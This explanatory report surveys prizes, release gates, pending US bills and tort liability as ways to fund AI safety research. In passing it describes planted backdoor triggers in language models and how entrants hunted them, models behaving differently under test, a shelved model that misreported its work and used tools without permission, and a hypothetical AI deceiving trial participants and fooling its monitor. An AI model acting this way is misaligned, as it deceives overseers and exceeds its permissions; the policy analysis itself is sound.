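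Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest only had to describe a method. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample published so far. It could earn $50,000 if it was new to the organisers and either looked sufficiently promising or could only be defeated with a new idea. *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. The organisers were pleased with the quality, but most proposals explored approaches they had already considered. They also admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

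The AI Alignment Awards asked for new ideas on AI systems that learn goals their designers did not intend, and on designing systems that will let people shut them down. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, though the organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* reports 118 submissions, seven main prizes totalling $61,000, and a few honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for two theorems on why useful agents tend to resist or seek shutdown, and a proposed way to train agents that do neither. The judge John Wentworth wrote that a proposal that won $11,000 "isn't particularly promising", but praised its author's grasp of the problem. The organisers were partly paying to find talented people, which may have been a good use of the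 money but is different from paying for demonstrated safety.

SafeBench awarded prizes for tests of AI systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it drew nearly 100 submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Judges considered how clearly each test assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. One winner, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, which government institutes in the US and UK had already used to examine leading models. Another tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. Regulators need to know whether a model can do these things, but developers could also train on similar exercises to make a model better at them.

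The trading firm Jane Street launched a more objective contest in February 2026, with a $50,000 prize according to Delaney. The organisers had altered three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, so that each would behave unusually after a particular input, which entrants had to identify. A small warm-up model responded to the first 15 digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody solved the other two.

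Kruger submitted triggers for all three large models after six weeks of work and thousands of tests. All three were wrong, although another participant replied that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge". tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also describes repeatable changes in behaviour unrelated to the official triggers. The organisers could easily reject such answers because they had planted the triggers themselves. An inspector looking for a trigger hidden by someone else would not know the correct answer and might well have accepted Kruger's report.

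### Where a target can be specified

Delaney considers the verification of computing power the most promising field for prizes, because experts can already specify in technical detail what they want. One example is a device that limits a data centre to running finished models, so its owner can't use it to train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a certain number of these devices, or offer a prize for a prototype that met standards of cost and quality. The field is also attractive to a funder worried about entanglement, because such a device would do little to make AI more capable. Delaney suggests further prizes for hardware security and for cryptographic methods that prove facts about a computation without revealing the rest of it.

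Prizes are harder to design for AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model with bad intentions. A prize could go to a team that used a weak model to catch at least a set share of a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed compute budget. Judges could score this fairly objectively, but they would first have to build the malicious model, and it might not resemble a real one.

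Some interpretability problems, such as finding hidden triggers, also suit a prize. But researchers change their minds about which methods are worth pursuing, so a prize for progress with a specific technique might be irrelevant a year later.

Delaney is pessimistic about a technical prize for alignment as a whole, because nobody can yet specify what a solution would look like. A funder could offer billions of dollars and have a diverse panel of researchers decide whether anyone had solved the problem, but progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. Annual prizes for the best papers are possible, though judging them would take a lot of experts' time. Prizes are also a poor fit for policy research, because judging a policy idea is often harder than thinking of one.

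A reader of Delaney's essay proposed prizes that don't require specifying the target in advance. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would judge who had done most to make things go well that year, each with more hindsight than the last. Each jury would award $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries would know which work had turned out to be useful and which had mainly accelerated capability. However, few researchers could support themselves on the chance of winning a prize ten years later.

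### The cost of losing entries

A prize has to compensate entrants for the risk of losing. If ten equally matched teams must each spend $200,000 to compete, entering is worthwhile on average only if the prize exceeds $2 million. A grant to one of them would cost a tenth as much, but the funder might choose a team that fails. A prize makes more sense if teams privately know their chances, because weaker teams will then stay out.

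The contest on eliciting latent knowledge produced a lot of duplication. The organisers could sort about 90 per cent of the 197 proposals into fewer than a dozen families, and said they had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. The rules limited the waste somewhat by letting the organisers publish a new counterexample during the contest and require later entrants to address it. The organisers also judged 30 proposals early, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records $70,000 for the work of eight people at that stage.

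Competitors for a large prize have good reason to withhold early results, useful tools and failed attempts. Delaney suggests paying smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share them. Sharing would reduce duplication, but with entangled research it would also spread any capability gains sooner.

Some good researchers can't afford to compete. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers of the hidden-trigger contest apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to prepare their models. Entrants could query the large models through the organisers' servers, but examining them more closely was expensive. The entrant behind *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* took the difference between the altered warm-up model and the original and multiplied it by about five, and the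 model began reciting the golden ratio. Trying this on the large models would have cost too much. Kruger rented clusters of eight high-end chips, but later regretted not running the same check.

Push funding can help here, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge, where DARPA paid small companies before they had won anything. A government could give every promising entrant free computing time and pay cash only to the winner.

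Delaney also sees an advantage in paying late. A donor whose investments are growing quickly could more than double the money by awarding a prize in a few years instead of a grant now. Another reader pointed out that this only works if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. Entrants who have to give up a salary or borrow at high interest will want a bigger prize to make up for the wait.

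### What the winner keeps

The winner of even a well-designed prize can still use whatever else it has learned. The three hypothetical projects from the discussion of subsidies each raised a safety score by 4 points. A $7 million prize for a 4-point gain would make all three profitable, but the developer would earn $13 million from extra pretraining and only $1 million from the detector. Like a flat subsidy, the prize does not change how the projects rank.

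A funder can stop entrants from winning through more pretraining by giving them all the same model and a fixed compute budget. They then have to find a better safety method. Delaney's control prize has roughly this form. The funder would still need to check whether the finalists' methods had improved the model's general ability, but checking a few finalists is much easier than auditing every safety project in the industry.

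How much the remaining capability gain matters depends on the result and on who wins. It hardly matters if the winning entry is a device that restricts what a data centre can do. If a university team finds a better way to train honest models, it probably can't build a frontier model itself, so the main risk comes from publication. The contest rules could require the sort of review a funder might attach to a grant. Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU might instead require winners to release their models as open source to spread the safety techniques, but with entangled research that would also spread the capability gains.

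The gain matters most when a frontier developer wins the prize, because that developer can immediately apply it to a much larger model. Such a developer also has the least need for a few million dollars and might have done the work anyway. It would care far more about permission to release its next model.

The problem would be smaller if the payment depended on the safety of the whole system. Safety in Jensen's model means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a capability gain that made disaster more likely would count against certification. The government wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research. A score for factual accuracy, by contrast, can rise while the model becomes more dangerous.

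A certificate covers one system at one time. Suppose an auditor certifies a developer with a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 19 to 1). The developer collects its subsidy, then doubles its system's performance without spending more on safety. If θ, which measures how much harder capability makes safety, is 1, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Spreading the subsidy over several years and repeating the audit before each payment would give the developer a reason to keep its system safe, but would do nothing about rivals that had copied the capability gain and never applied for a certificate.

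Rewards can also speed up the whole field. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), which also models a technology race, finds that rewarding developers who follow safety measures may speed up development while keeping their choices safe. This is a good outcome if the safety measures remain adequate for the more capable systems that arrive sooner. A government that doubted they would could still offer prizes for verification devices, because inventing them would leave the inventors with little AI capability.

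## Making release depend on proof of safety

A release gate forbids a developer to deploy a model until the developer has shown that it meets a safety standard. Frontier developers can ignore a prize of a few million dollars, but not a rule about what they may sell. The government doesn't have to classify research or pay for it, because developers will fund whatever research they need to get their products to market.

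### What a shorter wait is worth

Suppose a new model would add $10 million a day to a developer's profit, on top of what its older models earn. If missing safety evidence is all that delays the new model's release, research that ends the delay 30 days sooner is worth $300 million, which is 1,200 times the total SafeBench paid its eight winners.

The three invented projects from the discussion of subsidies show how this affects entangled research. On their own, the detector lost $6 million, training on human feedback lost $2 million and extra pretraining earned $6 million. If each also shortened the wait for release by 30 days, they would earn $294 million, $298 million and $306 million, making the detector well worth funding. Pretraining still comes first, but the gate applies to the finished model, and a more capable model gives evaluators more to examine. If that adds just two days to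 the evaluation, pretraining earns $286 million and drops to last place.

Human-feedback training then ranks first, and it adds its 4 points of capability. A gate does not prevent that. It lets developers sell new capability only as fast as they can show it to be safe, which may be all a government wants. But a gate with a low standard would hardly change what they work on.

The value of a shorter wait also depends on how long a model stays current. A developer loses little by releasing a model 30 days late if it can then sell it for 30 days longer, but frontier models are usually replaced too soon for that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a better model in mid-November, so a 30-day wait would have taken up more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time as the company's best product. A developer also profits while its rivals wait, so it has a reason to keep a good safety method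 secret.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. British law has since required offshore operators to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inspectors examine the argument instead of checking equipment against a list, so the operator can choose its own methods.

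A safety case for an AI model might begin with the claim that the model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary information, or that its safeguards block dangerous answers and nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Each step of the argument needs evidence, such as test results or a record of experts trying for weeks to get past the safeguards.

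*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is usually the easiest to show, but it stops being true as models improve. A developer whose model can obviously hack can no longer argue inability and has to fund research on control or alignment. A release gate can therefore require more safety research for more capable models without anyone changing the standard.

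The burden of proof determines whether developers can release a model when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive, as it often will be for AI. Suppose the evidence shows that two of ten models are safe and one is dangerous, but is unclear about the other seven. Developers can release nine of the models if the government has to prove danger, but only two if developers have to prove safety.

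The effect on research may matter more. If developers must prove safety, a developer unsure whether its model is safe has a reason to investigate further, because it needs better evidence to release the model. If the government must instead prove danger, further investigation can only hurt the developer. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman who supports putting the burden on developers, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

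A safety case can also be a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although engineers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had left unresolved about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified. Developers of a popular AI model could easily assume, in the same way, that its successor must be safe.

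### Catalytic converters

The 1970 Clean Air Act is the standard American example of technology forcing, which means demanding results that no existing product can deliver. Congress required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxide from 1976. Manufacturers could not sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it. They had shown little urgency before the Act, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, a case they settled.

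The law limited emissions but let carmakers choose how to meet the limits. General Motors developed the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas chemically, and most new American cars had one in 1975. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter. This research was entangled, too, but nobody had to decide whether it was for clean air or for better cars. With a converter cleaning the exhaust, engineers could retune engines they had earlier adjusted to reduce pollution, which improved fuel economy.

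The deadlines slipped repeatedly. In 1972 the EPA refused a one-year extension, but a federal court sent the decision back. The judges thought a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken extension, because it might shut down a major manufacturer. The agency then allowed the extra year, with interim limits strict enough to bring converters into use anyway. Both the agency and Congress later granted further delays.

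| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The case that the law caused the invention is still strong. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (*Forcing Technological Change*, 2010) studied patents on car emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and credited the standards with driving innovation. They had no unregulated car industry for comparison, but a catalytic converter is worth almost nothing to a driver, so it is hard to see who would have paid for one without the rule.

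A release requirement might be easier to enforce for AI than for cars. The EPA threatened to stop production of nearly every new car, and few people believed it would. A government can block a new AI model without closing the company, because the developer can keep selling its older models.

Certification also led some manufacturers to build cars that passed the test but polluted more on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and turned up the pollution controls during it. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they might behave more safely in tests than in use, even if no one at the company intended it.

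Even an honest manufacturer has no reason to do better than the rule requires. The economist David Popp found this in patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur from power-station smoke. While the law required new coal plants to install them, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur.

### Drug approval

Since 1938 American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 that it also works. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the law.

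The 1962 US drug law probably caused only part of the fall in the number of new drugs, since the fall began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This comparison suggests that the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, though other differences between the two countries could explain part of the gap.

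Some of the missing drugs were no loss. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed more than 3,000 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found that about 30 per cent did not work. Peltzman thought that doctors and patients were already good at abandoning useless drugs. But the requirement also made the controlled trial a routine part of drug development, and companies and universities spent decades improving it. Requiring proof of safety before an AI model's release could similarly create a market for better testing methods, which are now among the scarcer products of safety research.

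Requiring proof of safety before release also favours whatever a developer can prove quickly. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies run far more trials on cancers that kill quickly than on early-stage or preventable ones, because a trial can show longer survival sooner. Companies invested more where the FDA accepted a faster measure than survival, such as blood counts in leukaemia. For AI, the requirement would probably shift money towards dangers that evaluators can test for in a week, such as answers about weapons, and away from studying how an agent behaves after months of unsupervised work.

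Faster substitute measures carry their own risk, because a product can meet them and still be unsafe. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors assumed that this would save heart-attack patients. A later trial found that 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The companies had met the standard honestly, but it measured heart rhythm rather than survival.

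### The model OpenAI shelved

So far, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company therefore sets the standard and judges the evidence, even though it loses revenue if it decides against deployment.

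OpenAI had been about to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

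OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of these results, so its gate did affect what it released.

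It is less clear whether the gate produced any new safety research. Instead of holding GPT-6.1 Astra until researchers had repaired it, OpenAI moved on to later models that it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. That model might be safer because someone found a better way to train honesty, or because OpenAI repeated the training more carefully with methods it already had. When the next model is only weeks away, abandoning a failed one can be cheaper than finding out what went wrong, so the developer has much less than $300 million to gain from research on the failure.

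The evidence of new safety engineering is better. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

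These changes, though, followed an accident in which an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. They did not come from a product waiting to go on sale. So far, there is clearer evidence of delay and tighter containment than of discoveries in alignment.

### What the law requires now

Neither the European Union nor any American state makes frontier developers wait for approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and restrict or recall their models. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to give regulators a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates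 AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's reporting duty has important limits and could leave some incidents unreported.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new model, but a developer can publish a worrying report and launch the model the same day. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the governor's amendments replaced that rule with duties close to California's. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that its choices will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

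### The federal proposals

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before politicians turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before developers could sell them. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

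By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, which would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's leaked draft, examined in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), would make blocking a model much harder.

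| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Standard for release | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Government approval | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | The government |
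| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | No federal standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported, is the clearest example of a release gate. The developer can't sell until it has approval, so it bears the consequences if evidence is missing.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. According to LawAI, it began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated for months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June draft, which would have temporarily overridden state rules. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

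The July version also shows why a fine is a poor substitute for the power to stop a model. The civil penalty was at most $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A developer earning $10 million a day from a model could pay that for a single violation and still keep $9 million a day.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate more than the release of models. Evaluators working inside the companies would test models before staff used them as well as before sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew or how fast it increased the inputs used to develop them. The Center could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

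A growth limit doesn't require anyone to label research either. A regulator could allow faster growth to developers with stronger evidence of safety, which would make safety work worth money to them long before they had a product to sell. But officials would have to measure capability well enough to limit it, and a ceiling on general capability would also hold back safety work that makes models more capable. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and OpenAI could release perhaps eight flagship models in that time at its recent pace. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

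Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes critics who say nothing in the draft directed the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

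A court protects companies from officials who might block a model to punish its maker, and Hashim notes that the executive branch had already singled out Anthropic. But this design puts the burden of proof on the government, so the developer gains little by investigating an unclear result. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on security and automated AI research.

After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise its bill and called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November its chief executive set out principles for legislation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

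*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from the Senate's own negotiations. The draft would have created a duty of care and a power to block releases, and it would have overridden state AI laws.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defined deployment as making a model available to a third party, though it also required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California and EU law, applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones.

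This is a serious gap, because the August incident at OpenAI involved an unreleased model. A strict gate could make the gap worse, because a developer that can't sell its best model has spare chips to run the model on its own research, including research on the next model. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

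Drug law offers a partial answer. Companies must submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, years before they can apply to sell it. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to make a short safety case before its staff gave a model access to important systems, and a fuller one before release. OpenAI's framework already does some of this by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. However, the internal review would create a weaker incentive to invest in safety than the release review, unless the model was so useful inside the company that a delay would do it significant harm.

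### Small firms and useful products

Proof of safety costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. If a safety case costs $20 million, a developer earning $10 million a day recovers the money in two days, while one earning $100,000 a day needs more than six months. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found this pattern in the drug industry, where FDA rules sharply reduced the research productivity of small companies, while large ones gained sales as competition weakened.

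Exempting small developers helps, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. But a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model if it has rich investors. A threshold based on capability would fit the danger better, and public money could pay for small developers' evaluations. Private evaluators also need oversight, since large developers will be their best customers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill would have had the government's auditors report every year on whether the evaluators remained independent.

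Delay can also lead to deaths. British patients had some important heart drugs years before Americans did, partly because the FDA was slower. But the same caution kept thalidomide off the American market around 1960, when the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Officials will tend to wait too long for the same reason that publication reviewers tend to withhold too much.

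If a new model would bring the public $20 million more in benefits each day than existing models do, a 30-day wait costs $600 million. The wait is worth that cost if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. The money is wasted if the evaluators spend the month repeating tests that the previous model already passed. A regulator could avoid much of the cost by approving minor updates quickly and keeping long reviews for models that can do something new.

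## Liability for harm as a reason to invest in safety research

Liability law lets a developer decide whether to release a model and makes it pay damages if the model hurts someone, whereas a release gate needs officials who can judge the model before the developer sells it. Courts already handle car crashes and surgical errors this way under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Tort law can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, which a release gate might miss. Nobody has to classify the developer's research, because the court looks at the harm and, under some rules, at how careful the developer was.

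### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, thinks courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

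People can reduce a risk by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity, and negligence law mostly addresses care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil thinks a court would probably not hold OpenAI liable if the company ran all the usual tests on a model and a criminal then got past its safeguards to carry out a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

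Suppose a developer would earn $80 million from a new model that has passed all the standard tests but still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected damage of $100 million. New research costing $30 million would remove four fifths of the risk, reducing the expected damage to $20 million. Under negligence law, the developer can skip the research and keep the $80 million, since a court is unlikely to call it careless for not inventing a new precaution. Under strict liability, it would lose $20 million on average by releasing the model as it is, but make $30 million on average by doing the research first. If the research cost more than $60 million, the developer would do better to avoid the risk by keeping the model off the market.

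American product liability law is nominally strict, but in most AI cases it would work much like negligence. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil explains that a manufacturer is liable for an item that was made incorrectly, however good its quality control, but an AI developer is unlikely to ship a copy of a model with the wrong weights. A victim would more likely have to argue that the design was defective and that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make that kind of model safe, the victim cannot identify such an alternative.

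### The case for leaving the remedy to the developer

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers put others at risk without paying for it. A regulator who writes safety rules has to know both how dangerous a system is and what its developer should do about it. Under strict liability, the second question is left to the developer, which has the engineers, the model and the test results. The developer can fund interpretability research, restrict who uses the model or postpone the release, whichever reduces its expected damages most cheaply.

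Liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has discovered yet. Weil thinks regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but have few ways to make them look for better ones. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objected that the best practices might be inadequate. Anthropic described them in its letter as "the subject of original scientific research".

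Liability could also change how the three invented projects from the discussion of subsidies rank by profit. Suppose each project's 4 points of safety reduce the developer's expected damages by $8 million, and each point of capability increases them by $1.5 million because a more capable model can do more harm. The detector then goes from a $6 million loss to a $2 million profit. Human-feedback training, with 4 points of capability, goes from a $2 million loss to breaking even, and pretraining, with 12 points, goes from a $6 million profit to a $4 million loss.

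No official has had to measure either score. If capability made accidents rarer instead, the developer's expected damages would fall and pretraining should come first. The developer pays for the net effect of what it builds, which is probably the best argument for liability when safety and capability research are entangled. But liability works only if the developer expects to pay for the harm, and the developer can't pay for the worst harms.

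### Charging in advance for a catastrophe

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a company with $20 billion takes a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the public is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most its $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $40 million. A severe enough catastrophe may also leave no courts to hear the case. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

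He would therefore make developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, hides this from the staff, and fools the AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants ill and they sue. The system has acted against its owners' wishes, but in a way the legal system can handle. The people who deployed it could not have been sure that its failure would do so little harm.

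Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. They can sometimes add punitive damages, and Weil would use these to charge for the catastrophe that did not happen:

1. The court awards compensation. If 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, this comes to $10 million.
2. The jury estimates the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. If deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average, the expected harm is $2 billion.
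3. The jury divides that $2 billion among the participants. Each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The total is $2.01 billion, which covers the whole risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million in punitive damages for $2 billion of risk. To charge the developer for the full risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion in punitive damages, ten times the original $2 billion.

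The general formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can allow for this:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last two symbols concern how closely the small accident is related to the large risk. With a 10 per cent chance of $10 million in harm, CT is $1 million, so each participant receives $200 million. Weil also suggests that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, but that would bring the award back to $20 million and charge the developer for only a tenth of the risk.

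The developer may be unable to pay the larger award. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths at the value US agencies put on a life. If $10 billion were also the most the developer could pay, it would face only half the proper charge in this example.

The scheme therefore works only if small accidents, or "warning shots", are much more common than catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the greatest insurable loss. With only 10, the damages would probably not make developers take the most extreme risks seriously. He accepts that something like drug approval might then be necessary as a backstop. He would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous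 their models could be, which would help with firms that could not pay damages themselves.

### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer that has to pay billions of dollars for a warning shot will try hard to avoid one. It might do this by making its systems safer, or by removing the visible failures and leaving the dangerous tendency in place. The clinical-trial company, for instance, could train its system never to lie to patients without finding out why it had deceived its monitor. Small accidents would become less common, but a large one would be just as likely and there would be less warning of it.

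When a reader of Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* raised this worry, Weil agreed that it was a real problem and said the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how closely each small harm is related to the large risk. EP measures this for the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

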